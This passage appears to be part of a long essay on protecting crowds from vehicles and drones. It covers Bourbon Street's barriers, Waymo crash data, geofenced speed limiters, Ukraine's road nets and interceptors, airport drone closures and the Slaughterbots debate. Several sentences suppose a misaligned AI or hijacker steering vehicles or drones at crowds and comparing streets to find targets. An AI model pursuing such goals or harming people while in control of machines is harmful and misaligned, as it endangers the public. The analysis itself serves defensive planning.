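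Federal officials pressed New Orleans to protect Bourbon Street in 2017, after a series of vehicle attacks abroad. Workers began installing the first bollards that December as part of a $40 million safety plan, according to Police1. The bollards slid into position along tracks in the roadway. *New Orleans' planned new Bourbon Street barriers only crash-rated to 10 mph* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried in West Hawaii Today, found that the tracks often jammed with litter, including Mardi Gras beads. To unlock a barrier, a worker had to reach into a pool of rainwater, spilled drinks and other filth, and the city struggled to find anyone who would do it. The manufacturer, Heald, says that its system works with basic cleaning, and that it did not malfunction on the night of the attack because nobody had moved it into place.

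Even working barriers were often open. In ASIS International's *Bourbon Street Reopens*, Aviv of Interfor, a security firm that had assessed the street, says local businesses told the firm that the bollards got in the way of food and drink deliveries. CBS News reported that a confidential report in 2019 warned officials that the bollards needed repair "immediately". The replacement work began in November 2024 and finished in February 2025, according to the City of New Orleans' *Bourbon Street Bollard Assessment & Replacement Project*.

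The new bollards would not have stopped the truck either. In April 2024, engineers working for the city modelled a pickup entering Bourbon Street and found that it could be travelling at 12 to 70 mph, depending on where it entered. The city then chose posts rated for 10 mph. A vehicle has 44 per cent more kinetic energy at 12 mph than at 10 mph, and 49 times as much at 70 mph. A person familiar with the planning told Reuters that such a post could still slow or damage a faster vehicle.

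The jammed tracks help explain the choice. Bourbon Street carries ordinary traffic for much of the day, so workers have to put the barriers up every evening and take them down again. The chosen posts weigh 44 pounds each, and one worker can handle them. Similar posts rated for 20 mph weigh 86 pounds. Posts with the highest rating, for a 15,000-pound vehicle at 30 to 50 mph, would have needed a crane or other heavy machinery every day. A barrier that is in place one night in three can stop at most a third of the vehicles that come at it at night, whatever its rating. The city had learned this from its first system, but it overcorrected by buying a barrier too weak for even the slowest case its own engineers had modelled.

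The main review came from Teneo, a consulting firm whose risk business is led by William Bratton, a former New York police commissioner. KRDO reports that Teneo blamed staff shortages, inadequate barriers and poor coordination between agencies. It recommended closing the first nine blocks of Bourbon Street to vehicles, with exceptions for emergency services, deliveries and hotel drop-offs. Axios' *Can Bourbon Street go car-free?* (2025) reports that the city's police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, called a full closure the "gold star" for security, but that residents and street entertainers objected. The New Orleans Police and Justice Foundation, which had hired Teneo, cautioned against "simplistic, reactionary responses".

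A year after the attack, the street still had no permanent barrier that could stop a fast vehicle, although the city had known about the danger for more than eight years. Michigan Public's *National Guard arrives in New Orleans for 1st New Year's* (2025) describes officers pushing 32 large steel barriers into place every night that can withstand only low-speed collisions. The local police captain, Samuel Palumbo, asked for gates that could stop a vehicle at 50 mph. In December 2025, a New Orleans City Council committee heard that installation would take 22 to 23 weeks and left the decision to the incoming mayor.

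No rated barrier stood in the truck's path on Bourbon Street, so the attack is poor evidence against steel barriers. It does suggest that a city can't be relied on to buy the right barrier, maintain it and close it every night. Hardening doesn't require the driver to behave well, but the protection on Bourbon Street still depended on cleaners, delivery schedules, police staffing and a council vote.

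### What protection costs

By early 2026 the proposal was for swing gates rated at 40 mph, at about $1.5 million. The radio station ALT 92.3 breaks this down into $1.3 million for the gates and $190,000 for installation. Louisiana had meanwhile spent about $900,000 renting the temporary barriers for the Super Bowl and Mardi Gras season of 2025, and the city paid at least another $158,000 over nine months. The rentals therefore consumed about 70 per cent of the price of permanent gates. (The station also gives a rate of $28,800 a week for all 32 barriers, which is hard to reconcile with the total, since $900,000 would pay for 31 weeks.)

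ProtectUK's British police guidance, *Hostile Vehicle Mitigation (HVM)* (2020), warns that repeatedly renting temporary barriers is expensive. It suggests installing gates or foundation sockets in advance so that staff can close a street shortly before an event. British towns can also borrow temporary barriers from a national stock at fairly low cost. The guidance lists seven options for a street, from banning all vehicles to doing nothing.

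Doing nothing is sometimes the right choice. Suppose that the New Orleans gates last 15 years, which makes them cost $100,000 a year before staff and repairs. American transport officials value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million. If the gates would prevent D deaths in an attack, they pay for themselves when the yearly probability of an attack is at least

p = 100,000 / (13,000,000 × D).

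If an attack would kill 14 people, the gates are worth their cost if they prevent about one attack in 1,800 years. Bourbon Street clearly meets that standard, but an ordinary shopping street might not. CISA counted 111 intentional rammings in the United States in 23 years, or about five a year. If these were spread evenly over 10,000 crowded places, each place could expect one in about 2,000 years. If each attack killed four people, the gates would save about $26,000 a year per place, a quarter of their cost. The number of places is invented and the estimate ignores injuries, but it shows why a measure can be worth its cost on one famous street and not on most others.

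Terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins made the sceptical case in RAND's *Vehicular Terrorism* (2017). He found about 40 deliberate vehicle attacks worldwide since 2000, which killed 167 people. The 2016 attack in Nice accounted for half of those deaths, and the median attack killed one person. He points out that cars kill some 6,000 pedestrians a year in the United States alone, and that nobody demands that cities be rebuilt because of it.

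Jenkins's total is probably too low as a count of attacks of every size. In another article from ASIS International, Aviv puts the number at more than 200 in 25 years. But Jenkins's comparison holds even if the true figure is several times higher than his. It also suggests, though he does not say so, that 6,000 ordinary deaths a year might justify rebuilding a street even if terrorism alone cannot, and many of the same barriers would serve both purposes. By the calculation above, gates would cover their cost if they prevented one accidental death every 130 years, even without any attacks.

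### Whether attackers go elsewhere

Jenkins also doubts that barriers would stop a determined attacker from "driving a bit further" to get much the same result. Railway suicides mostly did not move to other stations, but attackers may be more flexible. Aviv sees little sign that past attackers studied their routes beforehand, although he thinks the New Orleans attacker did. A barrier may prevent an attack if the attacker acts on impulse or has settled on that place for its symbolism, but an attacker who plans may choose another street.

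Nobody has measured well whether barriers against vehicles lead attackers to switch to other targets or methods. The best-known evidence on terrorism in general comes from *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which examined how the pattern of attacks changed over time. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell but assassinations of officials outside the walls increased. Both findings concern organised groups, which could switch methods more easily than a lone attacker with a rented truck.

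A barrier can save lives even if the attacker always moves somewhere else. If an attack on the protected street would have killed 14 people and the attacker kills 4 in another place instead, the barrier saves 10 lives. The benefit disappears only if the second place is just as crowded, so protecting half of a parade route makes less sense than protecting one exceptionally dense block. Displacement is a greater concern when a hijacker controls many vehicles at once, or when an AI has the wrong goals and a good map, because either could compare every street in the city before attacking.

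### Ordinary crashes

Road engineers have much better data on accidents, and their results are mixed. Elvik (1995), in *The safety value of guardrails and crash cushions*, pooled 32 studies. Barriers between opposing lanes were associated with about 30 per cent more accidents, since a car that might have recovered on an empty strip of grass now hits something. Each accident was about 20 per cent less likely to kill. Together, these figures imply no fewer deaths (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Roadside guardrails were associated with 27 per cent fewer accidents and a 44 per cent lower chance of death in each.

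Median barriers have since had more encouraging results where head-on crashes are the main danger. Sweden put cable barriers down the middle of many wide rural roads, and deaths on those roads fell by roughly three-quarters. The US Federal Highway Administration credits median barriers on rural four-lane motorways with a 97 per cent reduction in crashes that cross the median. A vehicle that drifts towards oncoming traffic scrapes along the barrier instead of hitting another vehicle at their combined speed, whether its driver fell asleep or its lane-keeping program failed.

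In towns, slowing vehicles does more good than blocking them with barriers. In *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death*, Tefft (2013) estimated that a pedestrian hit at 24.1 mph has a 10 per cent chance of dying, and one hit at 40.6 mph a 50 per cent chance. Physical measures can slow vehicles by this much. In Oakland, Tester and colleagues (2004) compared children injured by cars with similar uninjured children, and found that living near a speed hump was associated with about half the odds of injury. Grundy and colleagues (2009) studied two decades of records from London and found that 20 mph zones, most of them with humps or similar features, cut casualties by about 42 per cent. Casualties on neighbouring roads also fell slightly, so the zones did not simply move crashes there.

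Speed limit signs achieve less without physical measures. When Belfast lowered the limit to 20 mph on city-centre streets without adding humps, Hunter and colleagues (2022) found little change in speeds or casualties. Signs are cooperative infrastructure, which works only when drivers comply, and many human drivers do not. In this respect, a driverless car may need fewer physical measures than a human driver, because its makers can program it to keep to 20 mph on every trip.

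All the drivers in these studies were human, so the results will not carry over to machines unchanged. Speed humps work mainly by making fast driving uncomfortable and hard on the suspension. A conventional driving program takes these effects into account only if it is designed to, and a hostile controller may ignore them. Tight corners and solid medians do not rely on discomfort. This difference hardly matters for accidents, but speed humps deserve a lower rank against hijackers than the studies suggest.

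### Driverless cars on roads nobody will fence

Most roads will never have barriers between traffic and people, so safety on them depends mainly on how well vehicles are driven. The crash records of driverless taxis show how much a better controller can achieve. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2025) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on similar roads in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

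| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% lower |
| Suspected serious injury or death, all types | 85% lower |

These effects are larger than those of the London speed zones, and they apply wherever the car drives. Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, which also chooses where and when its cars drive. Still, the paper passed peer review, and outsiders can check much of the crash count against reports filed with regulators.

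The mileage was too small to support much of a conclusion about deaths. Human drivers in the United States kill somebody about once in every 80 million miles, so they would cause fewer than one fatal crash, on average, in 56.7 million miles. The figures also do not describe driverless cars in general. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles and found that the automated ones did better in most conditions but had markedly higher odds of a crash at dawn or dusk and while turning. Their method compares the circumstances of crashes and does not count miles, so it is better for finding weak points than for measuring overall risk.

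An average can hide individual failures, such as one involving a driverless taxi operated by another company, Cruise. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible safe state in most circumstances, but the controller had failed to detect that a person was under the car, and neither a bollard nor a speed hump would have helped her.

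If driverless cars took over a tenth of American mileage and had half the usual rate of pedestrian deaths, they would save roughly 300 people a year, assuming the 6,000 deaths are spread evenly over all mileage. Waymo's injury figures show a much larger improvement than that. By comparison, Jenkins counted 167 deaths from vehicle attacks worldwide over some 17 years. For preventing accidents, then, the best investment on most roads is probably in improving the driver, whether human or machine. This argument does not extend to hostile control, because a controller's good safety record offers no protection once a hijacker has replaced the controller.

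### Brakes and limiters in the vehicle

A third group of measures is built into the vehicle and works independently of the driver. In December 2016, for example, a man drove a stolen lorry into a Christmas market in Berlin, in an attack that killed 12 people. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcasters NDR and WDR later reported that the lorry had stopped after 70 to 80 metres because its automatic braking system had responded to the collision. In Nice, five months earlier, a lorry had travelled more than a kilometre through a crowd and killed 86 people.

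The two attacks differed in many other ways, so the difference in death tolls does not measure the effect of the brakes. But the Berlin case shows that equipment designed for tired lorry drivers can interrupt a deliberate attack. European law had begun requiring such systems on new heavy lorries a few years earlier to reduce motorway crashes. Because the systems can mistake a shadow or a bridge for an obstacle, their designers generally let the driver override them. A system that nobody could override would protect crowds better, but it would sometimes stop a lorry abruptly on a motorway when nothing was in the way.

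Speed limiters involve a similar compromise. Heavy lorries in the European Union cannot exceed 90 km/h under their own power. The controller cannot override this limit as long as it has no access to the limiter, but the limit is set for motorways. A 40-tonne lorry at 90 km/h carries 12,500 kilojoules, about 17 times as much as the pickup at 80 km/h. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the EU have also had intelligent speed assistance, which reads signs and maps and warns the driver or eases off the accelerator. The driver can override it, so it only helps drivers who are willing to keep to the speed limit.

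Geofencing would let the speed cap vary by location. After a man drove a stolen lorry into shoppers in Stockholm in April 2017, killing five, the Swedish government asked its transport agency to lead trials in which lorries slow down automatically when they enter a digital zone. With a limit of 30 km/h in city centres, the 3,000-kilogram pickup would hit a barrier with about 104 kilojoules of kinetic energy instead of 741, and a far lighter post would stop it.

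Like a drone's digital no-go zone, however, this limit works only if the vehicle obeys it. If a hijacker switches it off, the light post would be hit with the full 741 kilojoules. Separate, protected electronics would prevent that, but the limit would still be only as reliable as the vehicle's location data. Lorries also stay in service for well over a decade, so for many years an attacker could choose one without the equipment. A city would have to wait until nearly the whole fleet had limiters before it could rely on them to justify lighter barriers.

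### A vehicle without a driver

Deterrence has always been part of what protects an ordinary street, because a driver who aims at a crowd is likely to die or go to prison. Someone in another country who misuses a driverless car remotely runs much less risk, although police may later trace an account or a payment. The threat of prison does not deter an AI with the wrong goals, although victims can sue its maker.

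Driverless vehicles also have lawful reasons to be close to people. Taxis stop at the kerb outside theatres and stations all day, and delivery vans may have permission to enter streets closed to other traffic. Teneo's exceptions for Bourbon Street cover deliveries and hotel drop-offs, which companies are now automating. Each exemption lets a vehicle past the barrier, which then cannot stop it from reaching the crowd. Jenkins suggested in 2017 that makers could program autonomous vehicles so that nobody could use them as weapons, but noted that hackers might undo the programming. A low speed cap in protected electronics is therefore a reasonable condition of entry for exempted vehicles. A delivery van has no need to exceed walking pace in a pedestrian street, and at 6 km/h even a 3,000-kilogram van has only about 4 kilojoules of kinetic energy.

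### The missing figures

Cities could settle much of the argument over the cost of barriers by recording every vehicle that enters a pedestrian space, including those that hurt nobody. CISA's figures on storefronts show how incomplete current records are. With a few years of data, a city could estimate how often a given street would need a barrier and compare that with the price, instead of waiting for a disaster before choosing a site. Cities should also record whether any existing barrier was closed at the time, since Bourbon Street officially had a barrier for seven years but was not effectively protected by it.

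Displacement is harder to study because attacks are rare. Researchers would need to know when many cities installed barriers, where later attacks, including failed ones, took place, and which targets the attackers had considered first. Court files and interviews with prisoners contain some of this information.

For driverless cars, the useful figure is the rate of deaths and serious injuries near dense crowds, reported separately by company and software version. An average over tens of millions of miles of ordinary streets does not show how a car behaves when a crowd is leaving a stadium. If the rate near crowds proves as low as Waymo's overall rate, cities could reserve concrete barriers for the places where a deliberate attack would be worst. Regulators already collect crash reports, but to calculate this rate they would also need companies to disclose how many miles their cars drive near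 dense crowds.

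## Nets, jamming and no-fly zones against drones

Drones can fly over kerbs and bollards, so defenders need other ways to keep them away from people. A net or a gunshot can physically stop a drone, and a jammer can disrupt the signals it receives. A no-fly zone in the drone's software works only if the software enforces it. Drones increasingly fly themselves, which weakens some of these defences much more than others. Most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, and the rest from airports.

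### Signals that a drone can do without

Most small drones have a pilot who sends commands by radio and watches the video that comes back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the drone cannot pick out the commands. Jammers can also drown out GPS and other satellite navigation signals, which are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Spoofing replaces those signals with counterfeit ones that make the drone miscalculate its position.

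Jamming doesn't affect a drone that doesn't use the jammed signals. Some military drones can't be jammed because they trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the commands and video, as NPR's *Ukraine strings nets over cities* (2026) explains. Others steer with their own sensors and software. This doesn't require much AI, since a conventional program can hold a course without outside signals.

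| Defence | Drone with a radio pilot | Drone on a fibre-optic cable | Drone that flies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net or screen | Works on small drones | Works on small drones | Works on small drones |
| Interception | Works if defenders find the drone in time | Works, but the drone is harder to find | Works, but a radio-silent drone is harder to find |
| Radio jamming | Works within range | Fails | Fails |
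| Satellite jamming or spoofing | Works if the drone navigates by satellite | Rarely matters, because the pilot steers by camera | Works if the drone navigates by satellite |
| Built-in no-fly zone | Works if the drone has one and it is switched on | Works if the drone has one and it is switched on | Works if the drone has one and it is switched on |

Nets work equally well whatever type of controller the drone has. This is nearly true of interception too, but defenders have to detect the drone first, and many detectors work by picking up its radio signals. If the drone sends none, defenders must rely on radar, cameras and microphones. The last row describes ordinary commercial drones, because someone who builds a drone as a weapon won't program no-fly zones into it.

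Jamming may make autonomous drones less accurate without stopping them from hitting a city. Russia attacks Kyiv with Shaheds, long-range drones of Iranian design. In December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, described two electronic "domes" over the capital, one against satellite guidance and the other against radio control. He said that Shaheds with autonomous guidance were still hitting the city "practically at random". According to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the attack of 2 December killed at least nine people and injured 49. If Beskrestnov is right, jamming spoiled the attackers' aim, which helps to protect a specific target such as a power station but not necessarily the flats around it.

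Ukrainian units have claimed much better results elsewhere. The 7th Air Assault Corps (2025), in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems*, said it suppressed up to 95 per cent of enemy drones electronically. This is a best-case figure, and the corps published it on a day that honours electronic-warfare troops. It may still have been roughly right where pilots flew most drones by radio, but it will fall as more drones use cables or onboard software.

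### Ukraine's road nets

The largest test of physical defences against drones is on the roads behind Ukraine's front line. Russian pilots hunt vehicles within 15 to 30 kilometres of the front with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft steered using the picture from an onboard camera. Ukrainian crews enclose the roads in tunnels of mesh stretched over wooden or metal frames. A drone that dives at a car catches its propellers in the mesh. NPR found the whole town of Izium under such nets. A barista there said the nets frightened people because they meant the front was getting closer.

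In February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a target of 4,000 kilometres of roads with anti-drone protection by the end of the year. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection* (2026) describes these as additional to the roads already protected. Ukrinform's *Від початку року розгорнули понад 1560 кілометрів антидронового захисту ключових доріг* (2026) reported that crews had built just over 1,560 kilometres by the end of September. To reach 4,000, they would have had to build about 26 kilometres a day for the rest of the year. In September they built fewer than six a day, and at that pace the year's total would be about 2,100.

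Finance.ua's *Україна облаштувала понад 2200 км антидронового захисту на дорогах* gives a newer count, from November, of more than 2,200 kilometres. This looks better, but it counts from April 2025 and so includes nets from before the target year.

The ministry has claimed a faster pace of construction than its totals suggest. It said that construction sped up from 5 kilometres a day in January to 12 in February, and that it expected 20 in March. But in the same statement it gave a total of 125 kilometres for February, or about 4.5 a day. Perhaps 12 was the rate on the best days. Construction was faster in May, at 211 kilometres, or nearly seven a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has built 822 kilometers of anti-drone road tunnels* (2026).

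Money may be part of the explanation. The government set aside an additional 1.6 billion hryvnias, which UNITED24 Media (2026) converts to $37 million. A regional official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front* (2026) put the cost of netting in the Kherson region at about $40,000 per kilometre. At that price, $37 million would pay for 925 kilometres, and 4,000 kilometres would cost $160 million. Netting is still cheap compared with street barriers, as the proposed gates for Bourbon Street would cost as much as 37 kilometres of it.

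Costs vary a good deal, even within the Kherson region. The regional plan allowed 261 million hryvnias for 217 kilometres, but the local news site MOST reports that a regional budget of 53.8 million covered more than 100 kilometres in 2025, at less than half the planned cost per kilometre. Some nets are donated from abroad, and the region rejects those of poor quality. Police in neighbouring Mykolaiv are investigating whether Kherson officials overpaid for nets. Oleksandr Prokudin, the head of the Kherson regional administration, disputes that they did.

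Nets also wear out, and attackers damage them. According to ministry figures in *Ukraine has netted over 1,000 kilometers of road* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), crews restored 55 kilometres and built 125 in February, but restored only 31 and built 325 from the start of June to mid-July. The difference could reflect the weather, the fighting or a backlog of repairs. If every stretch needed rebuilding once a year, a network of 2,200 kilometres would need six kilometres of repairs a day, as much as crews now build. The ministry still seems to regard nets as more than a stopgap. *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a new strategy makes protecting routes from drones a national priority until 2028.

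### What the nets have stopped

Ukraine has published detailed figures on the nets it builds but far less on the drones they stop. Prokudin made the strongest claim, saying at the end of 2025 that no drone had flown through Kherson's net tunnels. He added that a heavier type of drone had pierced nets at military sites, but fell onto the road before reaching its target. He is responsible for the nets and so has a reason to praise them, but his claim is somewhat more credible because he admitted that the heavier drone had pierced some.

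UNITED24 Media mentions footage of several Russian FPV drones hanging in a net on a supply road to Pokrovsk. Such footage shows that nets can catch drones, but not how often they do, since people choose which clips to post.

Officials also quote percentages, but these cover several defences at once and do not separate the effect of the nets. In January 2025 Prokudin said that his region shot down about 65 per cent of all drones in one week, and that 90 to 95 per cent of FPVs failed to reach their targets, according to NikVesti. 112.ua's *Drone attacks on Kherson region have increased tenfold* reports another official's claim that nets, jamming and gun crews together stopped up to 80 per cent.

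The same is true of Prokudin's annual figures for the Kherson region. Ukrinform's *Three-tier system to defend against Russian drones built in Kherson region* quotes him as saying that Russia used 97,000 attack drones there in 2025, killing 130 people and injuring 1,195. That is about one casualty for every 73 drones. Some of the other drones missed or hit empty vehicles or buildings, and jammers, guns and nets stopped an unknown share.

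United Nations monitors have better data on casualties, because they verify each case.

| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

The half-year figures in *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (Farge, 2026) show that deaths nearly doubled while Ukraine was building most of its nets. *The drone sees its target* (Frontliner, 2026) notes that July was the worst month of the war for this type of weapon. The increase doesn't show that the nets failed, because Russia could have launched more drones or sent them to places without nets.

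The 45 per cent fall in casualties from July to October, while the network grew, is also weak evidence that the nets work. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) suggests that a local ceasefire may partly explain the lower figures in the Kherson region. The army has also been taking people off the roads, which would reduce casualties there with or without nets. Euromaidan Press reports that ground robots carried out more than 66,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first half of 2026.

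A proper measurement of the nets' effect would resemble the study of platform doors in Hong Kong. Crews install nets over a road one stretch at a time, so researchers could compare attacks and casualties on covered and open stretches before and after the work, adjusting for traffic. The military probably has most of the data, but publishing it during the war would show Russia where the nets work worst.

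### What nets do not stop

Nets work only against drones below a certain size. A 3-kilogram quadcopter at 100 km/h carries about 1.2 kilojoules of kinetic energy. A Shahed weighs around 200 kilograms and flies at about 185 km/h, so it carries about 264 kilojoules, nearly as much as the pickup in the previous section had at 48 km/h. Mesh on wooden poles cannot stop a drone with that much energy, and it does not protect against artillery or glide bombs either. In October 2026, long-range missiles and drones caused 55 per cent of civilian casualties in Ukraine, and short-range drones caused 19 per cent.

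Even small drones sometimes get past nets. Near Kramatorsk, reporters from UNITED24 Media saw scorch marks along covered roads where Russian forces had tried to open holes in the nets, and found that drivers still speed up under them. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who travelled under the nets near Izium, writes for the Modern War Institute (2026) that nets do not solve the drone problem. He cites a Reuters report that fibre-optic drones have hit electrical substations despite jamming and physical screens.

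The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, assesses that Russian attacks on supply routes continued in 2026, after an earlier campaign had probably helped Russian troops advance. The nets have evidently not made the roads safe, but they may have made many journeys possible. Andreasen claims roughly this for them, arguing that troops need some protection that is always in place because guns, jammers and interceptors cannot be everywhere.

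### Shooting drones down

Nets can't stop the larger drones, so Ukraine has to shoot them down. It increasingly uses interceptors, small drones that chase and destroy other drones. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (2026) puts their success rate above 60 per cent and says that shooting down a Shahed with them costs less than 4 per cent of what it would with a Western missile. These are official claims, but they allow a rough estimate of how large numbers of attackers affect a defence.

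If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and defenders make k attempts at every drone, then the expected number that get through out of N is

N(1 − p)ᵏ.

President Zelensky said that Russia launched 850 Shahed-type drones in about a day in mid-October 2026 (quoted in Heins, 2026, *Russian attacks kill at least 17, injure 67 across Ukraine*). If each interception attempt has a p = 0.6 chance of success, one attempt per drone would let 340 through, two attempts 136 and three attempts 54. Up to three attempts per drone would take about 1,330 interceptors. Ukraine says that it built 100,000 interceptors in a year, or 274 a day, so one such attack would use up nearly five days' production. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when cloud or a radar blind spot spoils every attempt at the same drone.

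Russia has also introduced faster, jet-powered drones. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) reports that about a third of these got through in October. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that by early December Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces were shooting down 80 per cent of them, though he called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation". If both figures are right, the defence improved considerably within weeks.

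Whether costs favour the attacker, as Andreasen argues, depends on the drone. He cites a price of roughly $1,000 to $2,000 for an interceptor. At a success rate of 60 per cent, each drone shot down would take 1.7 interceptors on average and cost at most about $3,300. Outside estimates of the price of a Shahed run to tens of thousands of dollars, so the defender spends less than the attacker. An FPV, however, costs only a few hundred dollars, less than the interceptor. Nets are better suited to FPVs because a net can catch one drone after another. At $500 per FPV, a kilometre of net costs the same as 80 of them, and Russia uses at least 2,500 drones a week in the Kherson region alone.

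### No-fly zones after DJI's change

Outside of war, most people who fly a drone where they shouldn't are careless or badly informed. Built-in no-fly zones are well suited to preventing these mistakes, but DJI, the biggest drone maker, replaced its US zones with warnings in January 2025.

The FAA received 411 reports of illegal drone flights near airports in the first quarter of 2025, up from 326 in the same quarter of 2024. This 26% increase is consistent with the fears of DJI's critics. But a wave of mysterious sightings over New Jersey in December 2024 had also made people much more likely to report sightings, and many such reports turn out to be aeroplanes or stars. To tell whether DJI's change contributed to the increase, we would need to know how many of the intruders were DJI drones that the old system would have stopped.

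European rules require many new drones to have "geo-awareness", which is similar to what DJI now offers: it warns the pilot about restricted zones but does not have to stop the flight. The US communications regulator stopped approving new foreign-made drone models in December 2025 on national security grounds. Models that already had approval remain legal, so drones without an enforced no-fly zone will be in use there for years.

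Remote ID does not stop a drone either, but it broadcasts the drone's identity and usually the pilot's position, so police can find and talk to a pilot who has made a mistake. A drone that flies itself can also broadcast accurate Remote ID data, but there may be no pilot nearby for police to find.

### Airports

Airports are the hardest civilian sites to defend against drones because each external defence is either impractical or hazardous there. Nets can't cover a runway. Jamming may interfere with the navigation and radios of the aircraft it is meant to protect. Shooting drones down drops bullets and debris on whatever is below.

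The usual limits on a drone's weight and speed also help less when a drone collides with an airliner, because the airliner's speed adds to the energy of the impact. If an airliner hits a 250-gram drone at 250 km/h, the collision energy is about 600 joules, compared with about 25 joules from the drone's own motion.

Airports therefore mostly suspend flights until the drone has gone. This protects passengers, whatever is controlling the drone, but it means a cheap drone can close an airport. At London's Gatwick in December 2018, reported drones disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers, and police never identified a pilot. Copenhagen's airport closed for nearly four hours in September 2025. Danish police decided against shooting the drones down because of the people, aircraft and fuel on the ground. Munich's airport closed twice in early October 2025.

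A false drone sighting can close an airport just as a real drone can. Investigators could not confirm many of the European sightings of 2025, so better detection might keep more flights running than better weapons would. With better detection, the authorities would also know when it was safe to reopen.

### Who may stop a drone

Even where a defence works, the people at the site often have no legal right to use it. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down is a crime. Operating a jammer is also illegal. Congress has made exceptions for certain federal bodies. The defence and energy departments can protect their own sensitive sites, and since 2018 the justice and homeland security departments have been able to disrupt drones that threaten designated places and events.

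In December 2025 Congress extended these powers to state and local police and prison authorities, if their officers complete federal training and use approved equipment. Airport managers, stadium owners and power companies still have to call an authority that has these powers. The flight restrictions that the FAA proposed in May 2026 would make it easier to prosecute trespassing pilots, but would not give a site the right to stop a drone.

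EU rules cover how people may fly drones, but each country decides who may bring them down. In September 2025, Lithuania's parliament gave its army wider powers to shoot drones down. The following month, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot them down. In Britain, a 2021 act lets police search for drones and order pilots to land them.

Most of these laws assume there is a pilot to order, search or prosecute. When a drone flies itself, the power to act against the machine matters more. There are good reasons to restrict that power, since a nervous guard might hit a passer-by when firing at a drone, or fire at a helicopter by mistake. But if an airport has to wait for the police, the drone will often have left before they arrive.

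### The Slaughterbots dispute

Well before the war in Ukraine, researchers argued about whether defences could keep up with drones. In November 2017, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists obtain swarms of tiny drones that find and kill people without a pilot. The campaigners timed the release to coincide with United Nations talks on such weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was one of the people behind the film.

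Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied within weeks in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He granted that the film worked as propaganda but called its scenario "very much science fiction". One of his main objections was that defences would adapt. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered that attackers could make such drones cheaply and launch enough of them to overwhelm the defences.

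In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected armed groups to launch larger attacks, with more autonomy and eventually with drones that cooperate. Such groups had recently sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a tanker in the Red Sea. But he doubted that non-state groups would reach a scale that deserved the name "weapons of mass destruction".

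Scharre has been right about adaptation. Ukraine went from almost no road nets to more than 2,200 kilometres of them in about 19 months, while also building an interceptor industry. He has also been right about terrorists so far, since no terrorist group has carried out anything like the massacres in the film.

Russell and his co-authors have been right that numbers matter. A defence that stops four drones in five would still let 170 through in an attack by 850. ABC News' *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* (2026) reports that Russia also faces hundreds of Ukrainian drones in a night and that some get past its defences. Attackers have adapted to jamming, which was the cheapest way to protect a wide area, by using fibre-optic cables and onboard guidance.

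The war has not tested the film's central fear, because most FPVs still have a human pilot. Each pilot needs training and can fly only one drone at a time, which limits the size of an attack. Software that found its own targets would remove that limit, and the number of drones would then depend only on factories and money. Nets would catch these drones as well as they catch piloted ones, but most cities have none, and Ukraine started building them only once it was at war.

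The talks that the film tried to influence continued for nine more years. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

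A treaty's effect will depend largely on how it defines autonomous weapons. A drone that steers itself to coordinates chosen by a person may not count as one, even though jamming fails against it too. Like a built-in no-fly zone, a treaty works only on those who comply. But it could limit the supply of drones, which nets cannot do, because launching 850 drones in a day takes large factories, and nearly all of those belong to states or depend on their permission.

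## Homes and care, where harm depends on context

Nets and bollards protect people by keeping machines away from them, so they don't help when a machine's job is to wash someone. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes an imagined care home in 2036 where humanoids make beds, carry coffee and bring residents water for their pills. The caption of its opening picture is a resident's order: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty."

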